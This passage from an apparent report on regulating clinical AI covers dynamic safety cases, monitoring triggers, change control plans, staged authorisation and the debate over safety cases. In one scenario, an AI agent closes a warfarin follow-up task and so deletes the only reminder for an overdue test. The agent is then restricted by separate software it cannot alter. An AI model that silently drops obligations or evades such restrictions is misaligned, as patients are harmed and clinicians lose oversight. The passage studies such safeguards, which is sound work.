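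A regulator may already have approved a maker's update through a predetermined change control plan, but the hospital still needs to find out which claims in its own safety case the update affects. An update like ward B's could satisfy the first column of the table but break the assumption in the last column.

Most hospitals probably do not work like this yet. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews and found wide agreement that hospitals should monitor AI, but few shared standards for what should trigger action and little evidence from systems in routine use. Other sectors have similar problems. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI in use across several sectors. Few of the studies had tested their methods in realistic operation, and the methods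 rarely connected a warning signal to the person responsible for acting on it.

### Dynamic safety cases and STRAICS

A dynamic safety case includes these links in the argument. Beside the claim that nurses respond in time, for example, a reader would see last week's response rate instead of a simulation from two years ago. If the rate fell below its limit, the software would mark that claim and every claim above it as unsupported. The safety team could then immediately see how much of the argument the problem affected.

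The software can only monitor assumptions that someone has written down. If no one had considered that agency nurses might lack a login for the alert, those nurses could see no alerts while every measure stayed within its limits. Someone also has to decide whether care should continue while a claim is unsupported. No hospital appears to have published results from running a dynamic safety case for clinical AI.

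The most detailed recent plan for continuous assurance is STRAICS, short for Socio-Technical Resilience Assurance for Intelligent Clinical Systems, which Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026), in *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*, propose. It covers four areas: the technology, its fit with clinical work, the organisation's ability to learn from problems, and regulation and payment. Its triggers are unusually specific:

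- The population stability index, which measures how far the data have moved from a baseline, rises above 0.1 (investigate) or 0.2 (retrain).
- AUROC falls by more than 5%.
- The calibration slope is off by more than 20%.
- The Brier score, a measure of the error in predicted risks, rises by more than 15%.
- Six months have passed.

To calculate the population stability index, an analyst divides patients into groups and compares each group's share now (*a*) with its share at the baseline (*b*):

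PSI = Σ (*a* − *b*) × ln(*a* ÷ *b*)

If the proportion of patients over 75 rises from 30% to 46%, the index is about 0.11, which is just enough for an investigation.

A yellow alert calls for investigating the problem, an orange alert for recalibrating the model, and a red alert for returning to the previous version. Before the hospital changes anything, staff review the cause and the likely effect on patients. This review is essential because retraining on data from a broken laboratory feed would fit the model to faulty data.

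Kopanitsa's figures show roughly how the performance triggers might work. If the 5% means a relative fall, none of the four systems' averages for the first six months would have crossed the limit for AUROC or calibration slope. Over the later period, every system except C would have crossed at least one limit. Monthly figures might have crossed the limits sooner. The calibration of systems A and B had already clearly worsened in the first six months, so a hospital that acts on predicted risks might want a tighter limit. Al-Horani and Tadesse tell hospitals to adjust the thresholds to their own patients and tolerance for risk.

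The numerical triggers also cover only part of the framework: the model, its data and its age. If nurses stopped answering alerts, that alone would not set off any of them. Al-Horani and Tadesse recommend studying how often and how quickly staff respond, but the retraining scheme sets no limit for either.

STRAICS as a whole is a proposal that no hospital appears to have tried, but some of its parts have a longer record. Davis's team and others have tested monitoring and recalibration on past hospital data, and the mammography developer updated its product during live use. It is unknown whether the full set of triggers would protect patients or mostly create extra work.

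### AI agents that act over days

When an AI agent manages part of a patient's care over days or weeks, its earlier actions change the situation in which it acts next. The agent can therefore become unsafe for one particular patient even if the product and the hospital stay the same.

*Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding. The patient is travelling when a routine blood test is due. Following a clinician-approved protocol, an AI agent postpones the test, continues the usual dose, tells the patient that the last result was fine and closes the task. Each step is defensible, but if closing the task deletes the only reminder, nobody may notice that the test never took place.

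Liu and Liu propose a "trajectory safety case" for assessing, throughout the patient's course, whether it is still safe to let the agent act. That depends on the "recovery margin", the remaining opportunity to put care right. The margin has three parts: whether the patient's body can still tolerate a delay, whether staff can reach and treat the patient in time, and whether they have enough reliable information to know what to do. A good score on one part should not cancel out a dangerous gap in another.

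In the warfarin example, the safeguards would work like this:

1. A ledger records that the patient still needs a test, with a deadline and a named clinician. Closing the agent's task does not close this entry.
2. Separate software, which the agent cannot alter, checks the deadline.
3. If the deadline is close and nobody has confirmed a test, the software restricts the agent. It may still contact the patient and make recommendations, but may not postpone the test again or change the dose.
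4. The anticoagulation service receives the history and the unfinished tasks. If it does not accept the case in time, a backup service gets it.
5. A clinician reviews the patient and decides whether the agent may resume, with which powers and for how long.

Under this plan, the developer would supply evidence about each version of the model. The hospital would own the safety case, because only the hospital knows how quickly its staff can take over. An alert on a clinician's screen would not count as a handover until the clinician had understood the patient's situation and accepted responsibility.

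Tests of agents give some reason for such caution. Liu and Liu cite one benchmark in which the best agent completed 46% of 100 long tasks in electronic records, and another in which agents completed 93% to 100% of their tasks but scored 32% to 88% on the quality of their triage decisions. Completing a task is therefore poor evidence that an agent made a safe decision. Neither benchmark tests whether agents safely carry unfinished work from one episode of care to the next.

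The proposal has had no prospective trial. Nobody has validated the recovery margin as a clinical measure, and the limits that would restrict an agent do not exist yet, even for warfarin. Liu and Liu acknowledge that the safeguards could interrupt clinicians too often or lead them to approve requests out of habit. A hospital could also catch the missed warfarin test with a simple list of overdue tests, and the full scheme would have to do better than that list to justify its cost. Liu and Liu suggest comparing the scheme with existing safeguards, and interrupting agents at random to see how quickly and how well a clinician can take over.

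## How can approval keep pace with products that change?

A hospital can keep its own safety case up to date, but the maker decides when the product changes. Regulators in Britain, the United States and the European Union are developing approvals that allow for these changes. Their proposals differ in what the regulator approves, what the maker may change afterwards, what evidence the maker must provide and who can stop a bad update.

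### Why a single approval fits software badly

In Great Britain, a maker that updates a certified device must judge whether the change is "significant". If it is, the approved body must review the device again. This judgement is difficult, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), which describes a year's work on seven AI products. The guidance is old, many makers use newer European guidance instead, and approved bodies settle questions case by case.

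One of the seven products, PANProfiler Colorectal, analyses digital slides of bowel tissue. Its maker, Panakeia, compared version 1.0 with version 1.1, which had better training data and performed better. The purpose, clinical claim and risk class stayed the same, but the MHRA accepts that current guidance does not make clear when such an improvement counts as significant. A maker that misjudges this may put a useful fix through a long review unnecessarily or release an important change with no outside check.

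A change can also be significant even if the model stays the same. DeepX AI sorts skin lesions by how urgently they need attention. If its maker removed the step in which a clinician confirms the result, the device could become riskier and might belong in a higher class.

Generative products can go beyond their approved purpose even without an update. Tortus AI makes a voice tool that listens to consultations and writes the notes. HTN reports that products that only transcribe, summarise or draft for a clinician to review are not medical devices under current British rules, so it matters whether the notes stay within those limits. When Tortus checked notes from real use, about 39% showed signs of going beyond the product's purpose, compared with 20% when guardrails were switched on.

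One guardrail removed invented content and worked in both laboratory tests and real use. The other blocked attempts to manipulate the software. It helped in the laboratory but made no significant difference in real use, because ordinary users were not trying to manipulate the software. The fall from 39% to 20% therefore presumably came mostly from the first guardrail. This is a company's own study, and a note that strays from its purpose may not harm anyone. But a regulator that had seen only the laboratory results would have overrated the second guardrail.

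### What a change control plan contains

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a maker seek approval for certain future changes along with the product. Baker McKenzie's *AI as a medical device* (2023) describes five joint principles for these plans that the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published in 2023. The United States has gone furthest in using them. Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve such plans in 2022, and the agency finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Like other FDA guidance, it does not bind makers.

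The FDA expects a plan to have three parts. For the deterioration alert from earlier sections, with invented limits, they might look like this:

| Part | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | What the maker may change | Retraining on the past year's records, with the same inputs and the same kind of patient |
| Modification protocol | How the maker collects data, retrains, tests and releases | A test on 3,500 patients whose records the model has never seen, with sensitivity of at least 80% and specificity of at least 90% |
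| Impact assessment | What could go wrong, and what limits the damage | Extra false alarms could slow nurses down, so hospitals can return to the old version within an hour |

Suppose the maker retrains the alert, and the new version scores 82% for sensitivity and 91% for specificity. The maker can release it without another review, because the FDA has already approved both the type of change and the test. The maker cannot use the plan to offer the alert for children, or to let the software start treatment without a nurse. Those changes alter the intended use, so they need a new review however good the results are. A maker that releases them without one is selling an unauthorised device, and the FDA can act against it.

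The update that made care worse on ward B had 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. It would be an allowed type of change but would fail this test. It would have passed if the plan had set a minimum only for sensitivity.

The size of the test matters too. If the maker must show with 95% confidence that the true sensitivity is at least 75%, and the new version catches 80% of cases in the test, the number of cases it needs is

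*n* = 1.645² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ (0.80 − 0.75)² ≈ 173

If 5% of patients deteriorate, the test needs records from about 3,500 patients. Reusing these records is risky because a version that is too weak has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. A maker that tried ten such versions would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one through, if the results were independent. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require new test data.

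Small losses can also add up. If the plan allows each version to be two percentage points less sensitive than the last, five updates could lower the alert's sensitivity from 80% to 70%. Comparing every version with the original would prevent this. The MHRA's programme recommends that guidance on significant changes cover cumulative effects.

### A plan for a language model

NHS England has tried writing a PCCP for Safe Summarisation, a language-model tool that drafts summaries for patients leaving hospital. According to the NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock*, the aim was to see how future rules could allow faster and more frequent updates.

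The plan covers changes to the prompt (the standing instructions to the model), the reference data, the underlying language model and the monitoring settings. Each type of change has its own trigger, evidence requirements, human sign-off and red, amber or green status. A change must pass checks on invented content, completeness and groundedness (how far the summary's statements rest on the patient's record), among others, before it goes ahead. The team tracks the same measures while the tool is in use, so a problem on the wards can block the next update.

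This link between monitoring and updating is the best feature of the plan, since a fixed test set would gradually stop resembling the hospital's patients. But the team found that it could not rely solely on one language model to judge another's output, and that clinicians still had to calibrate the automatic scores.

A new underlying model is the hardest change to classify. The team treats it as major or minor depending on whether the new model belongs to the same family and reasons in the same way. That is a reasonable first guess, but a model from the same family could still handle drug allergies differently. The model's supplier may also change its behaviour gradually, with no clear event to trigger the plan.

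Makers also do not know how much change a plan may cover. DeepX asked whether it could use one to correct poor performance on skin tones that are rare in British data. Such a correction seems worth encouraging, but the maker would have to show that it had not made results worse for other patients, and might need data from abroad to do so. The makers of Eye2Gene, which helps to identify genetic eye diseases, explored adding genes as scientists learn more about them. Its intended purpose would stay broadly the same, but patients would get results for the new genes that nobody had assessed at the first approval.

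### What Britain has accepted, and what is law

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, and the government accepted all of them on 6 October. The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) sets out first priorities and next steps. Acceptance commits ministers to a direction, but it does not change makers' legal duties until the law is changed.

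| Measure | Position |
|---|---|
| Stricter post-market surveillance | Law since June 2025 |
| PCCPs | In draft regulations published in May 2026 |
| A licensing regime for medical devices | In amendments to the Health Bill, September 2026 |
| Staged authorisation, more regular performance reports, new fines | Accepted as policy in October 2026 |

Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026) reports that ministers expected to adopt the draft regulations in December 2026 and bring them into force in June 2027, subject to Parliament's approval. An approved body would have to approve each PCCP before the maker could use it. Healthcare Today's *MHRA regulatory reform amendments tabled* (2026) describes the Health Bill amendments as supporting future development of licensing, so the details would come later.

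The PCCP rules would cover only products that an approved body oversees, which leaves out Class I. Latham & Watkins expect most medical software to stay in Class I under the draft. Makers of Class I software would not need a PCCP to avoid repeat reviews, because nobody reviews their products. The Commission found that many makers declare their own AI products to be Class I, and suggested that some of these products may need more oversight before hospitals use them.

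Most respondents to the Commission's call for evidence wanted major change, but they were divided on how much. The call drew just over 700 responses between December 2025 and February 2026, about two-thirds from individuals. Of the respondents, 73% disagreed that the current framework ensures safety and performance, 61% thought the requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient, and 65% wanted more done about post-market surveillance. According to HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026), 34% called for significant reform and 35% for a complete overhaul.

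Industry and the public could both tick "complete overhaul" and mean opposite things, so those last two figures may not show a consensus. Among industry respondents, 65% found the rules at least somewhat too restrictive, while 77% of public respondents found them too loose. The respondents also chose to take part, so the percentages cannot be read as national opinion. The Commission had better evidence of that from a representative Ipsos poll and from workshops with 78 members of the public. Workshop participants put accuracy first and treated human oversight as a critical condition for using AI.

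### Learner plates for new models

Under staged authorisation, the regulator first lets a maker use a product within strict limits, then widens that permission as real-world evidence builds up. According to the UK government, the Commission compares this to a learner driver's L-plates. New models would start under close supervision, in partnership with hospitals that can show they are ready to run them safely.

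The MHRA has yet to turn this into detailed rules, but an assistant that drafts discharge letters might go through stages like these:

1. The assistant writes letters that no patient receives, and reviewers compare them with the doctors' own.
2. Two hospitals use it, and a doctor checks every letter against the record.
3. If 3,000 letters in a row contain no serious error, 20 hospitals may use it, with checks on a sample of letters.
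4. If results hold up across those hospitals, the maker gets full authorisation.

The figure is 3,000 because, if one letter in 1,000 had a serious error, the chance of seeing none in that many letters would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding none would therefore give reasonable confidence that the true rate was below one in 1,000, provided the doctors were good at spotting errors. Two hospitals that each produced 50 letters a day could reach 3,000 in a month.

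If the maker swapped the language model partway through, after 2,000 letters, those letters would be evidence about a different product. The maker would have to start again or have an agreed way to decide how much of the earlier evidence still counted. Staged authorisation therefore needs to include something like a PCCP.

When the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare discussed early access in March 2026, its members wanted a clear definition of a "novel" system and stronger surveillance. They also insisted that early access should not reduce the maker's duty to show that a product is safe and improves patient outcomes. Some suggested a fast way to settle disputes, so a long court case would not interrupt access.

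### Monitoring, fines and the AI Airlock

The Commission also wants continuous monitoring throughout a product's life. Makers would report on performance more regularly and have a set way to tell the MHRA when it declines. The Commission recommends improving the Yellow Card scheme, through which staff and patients report problems with medicines and devices, and giving the public a way to search for safety information on a particular AI product.

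Today's surveillance rules rely heavily on incidents. The MHRA's programme report points out that some AI systems may change continuously and in ways that are hard to see, and that makers lack clear advice on what to measure, how often, and which signals matter. Statistical significance alone is a poor guide. A national service with 40,000 cases could detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 79.5%, which would probably call for no action, while a clinic with ten patients who have a rare eye disease could easily miss a fall to 60%.

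Monitoring could also cover the people who check the AI. Tortus reported a precision of 0.989 in real use, and experts at an MHRA workshop warned that users may look less carefully at a product that is nearly always right. They suggested tracking how long clinicians spend reviewing an output and how much they edit it. These signals are easy to collect but ambiguous, because a doctor who stops editing may have stopped reading or may be getting better drafts. A hospital could tell which by checking a sample of the letters the doctor approved.

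The Commission wants the MHRA to have stronger powers, including fines, to enforce the rules against makers that break them. The threat of a fine gives a maker a reason to report a fault it would prefer to keep quiet. It would not help if a ward had stopped answering alerts, because the maker would have broken no rule.

The MHRA has been trying out many of these ideas in the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox where makers and regulators work through problems together under controlled conditions, testing the rules as much as the products. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026, with seven products chosen from 51 applications. The MHRA says the programme is funded at £1.2 million a year until 2029. Applications for a third phase, on post-market surveillance and managing devices throughout their lives, opened on the day of the government's response, according to the Health Research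 Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

The Airlock is good at finding gaps in existing rules. It has produced much less evidence on whether the new instruments work. Four of the seven products took part only in simulations, and the makers wrote their own case studies. An independent evaluation by the research agency Woodnewton found that participants valued the programme, but some thought the workshops were too theoretical, and many wanted the programme to produce clearer guidance. Technical experts said testing needed six to twelve months, and the second phase allowed six.

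### The United States asks about generative devices

The FDA has not yet set rules specifically for generative devices. On 18 August 2026, it published a discussion paper, which does not change anyone's duties, and asked for public comments on assessing risk, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026).

The paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. A tool that drafts advice about a mild rash for a doctor to edit would be low on both, while a pump that set a patient's insulin dose by itself would be high on both and would presumably need much stronger evidence.

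Severity depends mainly on the disease and the treatment, so a maker can estimate it fairly well. Independence is harder to estimate because it depends partly on the hospital. A device may be labelled for use with a doctor reviewing every output, but if the doctor has ten seconds for each one, the software is acting almost alone. A regulator that used the label to place a device on this axis would put it in the same position at every hospital, even though its independence can differ between them.

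The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The number shows strong interest but doesn't measure support for each view, because a trade association and a single patient each count as one comment. One likely disagreement is over how much review to require before sale, as in the dispute about Harrison.ai's petition.

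Models that hospitals build for themselves raise a different problem. Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, has made a proposal for models built in academic medical centres. Such a centre both builds and uses the model, so it can correct the model, retrain staff and change the workflow itself. But it would also be judging its own work, and its results might not hold elsewhere. Any special approval route for these centres would need outside checks, and a new test before another hospital used the model.

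### Two sets of rules in the European Union

In the EU, a medical AI product can fall under both the medical device regulation and the AI Act. The device regulation generally puts diagnostic software in Class IIa or higher, so an independent certification body must assess it. Under the AI Act, adopted in 2024, AI in a device that needs such an assessment counts as high-risk, and its maker has further duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

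The AI Act has a version of the PCCP. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the maker specified at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification, so they do not require a new assessment. The maker must describe these changes in the technical documentation. Like the American plans, this provision helps with changes the maker can predict.

The Act also puts duties on organisations that use high-risk AI, which would include hospitals. They must assign oversight to people with the right training and authority, monitor how the system works, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. These duties address the care system more directly than anything in the American guidance on PCCPs, but they require much less than a safety case would.

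The original timetable applied these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, to August 2028 at the latest. A month later, it proposed simplifying the device regulation, which Latham & Watkins note could move some software down to Class I. The same proposal would stop most of the AI Act's high-risk duties from applying directly to medical devices. Both proposals need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to become law, so makers have had to plan for more than one outcome.

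The choice also matters in Britain, where manufacturers can sell devices that carry the EU's CE mark. If the EU lowers the risk class of software that reads scans, that software could reach English hospitals with less outside checking than it gets now.

### Early access and unproven products

Staged authorisation lets patients receive care from products that nobody has fully tested, and critics can object to that. But patients also face unknown risks after an ordinary approval, and more of them face those risks at once. Suppose tests before sale miss a fault that harms one patient in 500. A trial of 3,000 patients would harm about six. If the whole country adopted the product and used it 300,000 times before anyone noticed the fault, it would harm about 600.

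This reply works only if the early hospitals look for harm and can stop using the product quickly. It also leaves open whether the arrangement is fair to patients at those hospitals, who carry the risk for everyone else. They should at least know that the product is still being tested.

If hospitals have to prove that they are ready for AI, the early evidence will come from untypical ones, with good records, strong management and probably enough staff. A regulator that saw only wards like the well-staffed ward A could fully authorise a product that does much less for patients on ward B. The later stages should therefore include some ordinary hospitals, with extra support while they take part.

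### Plans that cannot foresee everything

A plan for updating a language model can limit the types of change and block any version that fails a test. It therefore doesn't need to list every way the model might later behave, which would be impossible. For example, if a retrained model starts leaving allergies out of letters, a check for allergies will catch the fault even if nobody predicted its cause.

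However, the test has to check for the right problem, and Tortus's second guardrail shows how easily a maker can prepare for the wrong one. Combinations of changes are also hard to foresee. The company Numan explored a chatbot for people losing weight that could remember past conversations, use blood results a clinician had reviewed, and tailor its advice to a condition. Each feature seemed low-risk by itself, but to workshop participants the combination made the product look like a medical device. A plan that approved the three features separately would have missed this, so the MHRA's programme suggests periodically reviewing how features interact.

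When a product behaves in a way nobody thought to test, the only protection is someone who notices the behaviour in use and has the power to stop the product. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) without good monitoring is therefore considerably weaker than it appears.

### Whether regulators can do the work

Continuous oversight requires enough staff to read the reports that come in. If the FDA wanted a report every three months on each of the 1,614 AI devices on its list, and each report took one person a day to review, the reviews would take about 6,500 days of work a year, or some 29 full-time reviewers. This doesn't include the time needed to investigate problems.

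British organisations have raised the same concern. ABHI, which represents health technology companies, told the MHRA that it needs more workforce capacity as well as better rules. The Airlock programme recommends that the MHRA secure enough resources for any extra surveillance. When advisers asked for long-term funding for this work, ministers accepted the request only "in principle", according to the UK government's *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025). Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation and sat on the Commission, says the "real test" is whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at scale.

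PCCPs should save some effort, mainly for approved bodies and makers, because approved bodies would not have to reassess every routine update. But much of the new monitoring would fall to the MHRA and hospitals. Standard reports would help, because software could sort them and staff would read only those that cross a limit. The MHRA would still need data that makers often lack, such as what happened to the patients and whether anyone acted on the output.

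### Which instruments reach the ward?

PCCPs mainly concern the product. The maker proposes the changes and the tests, and an approved body or the FDA judges them, usually without visiting a hospital. A good plan can include limits based on ward conditions, such as a maximum number of false alarms. But the same plan covers every customer, so its limits cannot fit every ward.

Britain's planned international route focuses more on the product. From 2028, makers could use an authorisation from the United States, Canada or Australia to reach the British market faster. This makes sense for a model's test results, which stay the same when the product is sold in another country, but a foreign authorisation doesn't show whether the nurses at a hospital in Leeds can respond in time.

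The FDA's axis of independence could take the care system into account if the agency asked for evidence of how clinicians review the output in practice. The EU's duties on users address the care system directly, but only in part. For example, a hospital could appoint a trained overseer, as the AI Act requires, and still have nobody free to answer an alert at night.

Staged authorisation is the approach most likely to test the product and the care around it together, because the evidence comes from real hospitals. But the regulator must ask how many alerts the nurses answered in time, as well as how accurate the model was.

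## Do safety cases make care safer, and who can do the work?

If regulators start asking how wards respond to an AI product, hospitals will have to answer. Under DCB0160, the NHS standard for organisations that deploy health software, hospitals should already be writing a safety case for each product. Critics object that nobody has shown safety cases prevent harm, and many hospitals lack the staff to write good ones.

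### The charge of confirmation bias

Leveson's systems theory supports much of the argument for judging the whole care system, but she is also the best-known critic of safety cases. In her slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she finds "almost no evidence" that safety cases are effective. Her main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A team that sets out to argue that a system is safe will find supporting evidence even if it is not.

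A safety case can reach a wrong conclusion even if every statement in it is true, because it can omit relevant facts. For example, a hospital that wants to show its doctors will catch unsafe advice from a sepsis dosing tool could cite the simulation in which intensive care doctors stopped most unsafe doses, but leave out that unsafe advice was probably far more common there than on a real ward.

In *NYTimes*, an exchange on an engineers' mailing list, Leveson (2014) argues that regulators should instead require a specific process, because people who must follow one do not get to choose which evidence the regulator sees. That would help, but a team can complete every step of a hazard analysis and still dismiss an awkward scenario as implausible.

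Rinehart and Graydon have examined what supporters claim for safety cases. Rinehart drew seven claims from published work and interviews, including that safety cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and allocate responsibility better. Graydon turned such claims into testable hypotheses, for example that one form of argument helps a regulator more than an alternative does. Graydon also co-wrote a NASA report on methods for calculating how much confidence a safety argument deserves, which found little evidence that any of them gives trustworthy results.

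Supporters of safety cases largely accept the criticism of the evidence for them. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) call the evidence for the method's value poor and warn that its community "risks a crisis of legitimacy". They add that very few safety activities of any kind have better evidence.

### The loss of a Nimrod

The standard example of a failed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft. Outside contractors worked on it in 2004 and 2005. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling. Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, recalls in *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017) that the contractors produced a large amount of paper declaring the aircraft safe and missed obvious risks. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes the review's verdict that the Nimrod safety case was "a lamentable job from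 start to finish". Haddon-Cave concluded that safety cases had led to a culture of "paper safety" and lulled people into a false sense of security.

Leveson goes too far in her slides when she says the investigation placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave also lists major reorganisation and funding cuts at the Ministry of Defence, and Sujan and Habli (2021), in *Safety cases for digital health innovations*, point out that his criticism covered poor risk management across several organisations. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, the review also found that a properly prepared safety case would have saved the aircraft.

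The Nimrod accident is therefore good evidence that a bad safety case can give false reassurance, but weak evidence against good safety cases. It is still a warning for hospitals, because the people relying on the document evidently didn't see how bad it was. A hospital manager who receives a 200-page report from a software company may not recognise a bad safety case either.

Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "experienced much higher accident rates". Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, replies that she gave no source and that published North Sea figures do not support her. Wilkinson helped develop the British offshore rules, so he has a stake in the dispute. His figures also begin in the late 1990s, several years after the rules came in, so they cannot show whether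 accidents fell after the rules were introduced.

Wilkinson also cites a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the offshore rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never before examined their operations in such a structured way. But opinions on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. Because the review covered perceived benefits, it shows that many people in the industry found the exercise useful, but not that it prevented accidents.

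### The reply from supporters

Sujan and Habli give two reasons for the lack of evidence. Industries such as aviation use safety cases to prevent disasters that are rare anyway, so researchers have too few accidents to compare. Practice also varies widely, and people who write safety cases often do not state what benefit they expect or how it would come about.

They also describe how a safety case might help. In 2020, England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch reported on hospitals introducing smart infusion pumps, which hold a digital library of drugs and doses. The hospitals it investigated did not properly understand who would use the pumps or how the pumps would work with other IT systems. Doctors could also become confused about a drug's concentration if the hospital's library did not follow a standard. A team writing a safety case would have to name the users, list the connected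 systems and justify a non-standard library, so it would be more likely to notice these problems before a patient received the wrong dose.

Habli and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the mindset behind safety cases is arguably the method's greatest strength, and conceded that without it the work can turn into bureaucracy. If they are right, most of the benefit comes from the thinking that goes into a safety case, and software that writes safety cases automatically could save time but remove that benefit.

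If supporters blame every failed safety case on the wrong mindset, no accident can ever count against the method. They need to say in advance how an outsider could recognise the right mindset. One sign might be how many changes a team made to the product or the ward because of what it found. If a hospital completes 50 safety cases and changes nothing, either all 50 products were already safe or the hospital treated the safety cases as paperwork.

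Supporters also say that healthcare must adapt the method. Sujan and Habli cite an Australian report that lists five conditions for success:

- an established way of managing hazards
- a legal duty to make the case to a regulator
- a competent and independent regulator
- involvement of the workforce
- a general duty of care on the operator

Most health systems do not meet the conditions that safety cases need to work, according to Sujan and Habli. The most important gap is probably the lack of rigorous challenge from a regulator. Wilkinson responds to the concern about confirmation bias by pointing out that British and Australian offshore regulators challenge each safety case rigorously. By contrast, an English hospital writes its own safety case under DCB0160, and its own Clinical Safety Officer oversees the work. In 2021, the NHS enforced its two clinical safety standards only for systems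 that connected directly to national infrastructure.

Sujan and Habli therefore suggested using safety cases, at least in the short term, to improve services rather than as a compulsory requirement. The focus groups in NHS England's later review wanted the standards to stay compulsory. A voluntary approach would avoid some box-ticking, but the hospitals that most need to examine their hazards might be the least likely to volunteer. It would make more sense to keep safety cases compulsory and have someone from outside the hospital check a sample of them for what the team left out.

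### No comparison with and without

No published study appears to have compared hospitals, or clinical AI products, with and without safety cases. After a large number of incidents with infusion pumps, the US FDA issued draft guidance in 2010, and final guidance in 2014, recommending that manufacturers submit a safety case. This gave researchers a good opportunity to compare adverse events before and after the guidance, but according to Sujan and Habli, nobody had evaluated its effect as of 2021.

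The alternatives to safety cases have no better evidence behind them. *Governance for safe and responsible AI in healthcare organisations*, a review of frameworks for acute care, found 77, and nobody had evaluated whether any of them made AI safer or more responsible in practice. Only 15 included an oversight mechanism, such as an AI committee, and only 10 had all four components the reviewers looked for: guiding principles, assessment methods, stages of the AI life cycle and oversight.

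A hospital that rejects safety cases for lack of evidence has no proven framework to use instead. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins say the useful question is whether, and where, safety cases are better than the alternatives. Staff who spend a month on a safety case cannot use that month to train nurses or repair a data feed.

### How many hospitals do the work

In early 2025, researchers sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England, asking which digital health technologies they used and whether each met DCB0129 and DCB0160. Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* reports that 204 replied and 178 gave full or partial data, covering 14,747 deployments. More than 10,000 of these (70%) had no documented safety assurance. In the median organisation, only 25.6% of technologies were fully assured. Patient Safety Learning's *Digital health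 technology compliance with clinical safety standards* (2025) therefore warns that three in four tools in a typical trust do not demonstrate compliance.

This is strong evidence of a widespread failure to follow the standards. The study covered digital tools of all kinds, so it does not give a rate for AI alone. Missing documents do not prove that a tool is dangerous, because staff may have dealt with a hazard without writing it down, but the next manager cannot check a safeguard that nobody recorded. An organisation that has no safety case for its current tools is unlikely to maintain a dynamic one for a language model that changes every few months.

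The 178 organisations had an average of about 83 deployments each, of which about 58 had no documented assurance. If a safety case took 10 working days, which would be quick for a complicated product, writing one for each undocumented deployment would take about 580 working days per organisation. That is more than two and a half years of work for one full-time person, not counting updates to existing cases.

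American hospitals face similar problems. Conteh and colleagues name hospitals' uneven capacity to govern AI as one of four critical gaps in US regulation. The other three are weak monitoring of products after sale, poor protection of equity and unclear accountability.

### Why small hospitals are worst placed

A hazard workshop takes about as long in a hospital with 100 beds as in one with 1,000, so it costs the small hospital far more per patient. The small hospital may also have no data scientist, and its safety officer may be a doctor with half a day a week for the job. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 frameworks and found that the resources they require create barriers for smaller organisations. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (2026) reviewed 19 frameworks and gave 17 of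 them low scores for how easily a health system could put them into practice.

More money would not solve every problem for small hospitals, because they also see fewer patients. In the earlier example, a hospital needed about 109 cases of deterioration to detect a drop in an alert's sensitivity. A hospital with four cases a month would need more than two years to collect that many, and the maker would probably have replaced the model by then.

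Hussein and colleagues propose a five-level scale that matches what a hospital should do to the resources it has. This is more realistic than expecting the same of every hospital, but a missed alert can harm a patient in a small hospital just as much as in a large one. If a hospital cannot carry out the checks a product needs, it should get help or use a simpler product.

Sharing parts of safety cases would reduce the work considerably. Twenty hospitals that buy the same alert do not need 20 arguments about its training data. A regional team could write that part once, and each hospital could add the local part, such as who carries the phone at night. But Sujan and Habli found few publicly available examples of clinical safety cases, and Habli, Alexander and Hawkins report that organisations have reused very few of each other's argument patterns, mainly because so few people publish their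 experience.

### Clinicians as a liability sink

Someone also has to answer for the care when the AI is wrong. Lawton and colleagues argue in a 2024 paper that clinicians can become a "liability sink", taking the blame for outputs that they did not create and may not understand well enough to correct. As Ryan, Porter and colleagues summarise the argument in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, a clinician may have to answer for what happens to the patient whether they are unduly influenced by a recommendation or ignore one that turns out to be good advice.

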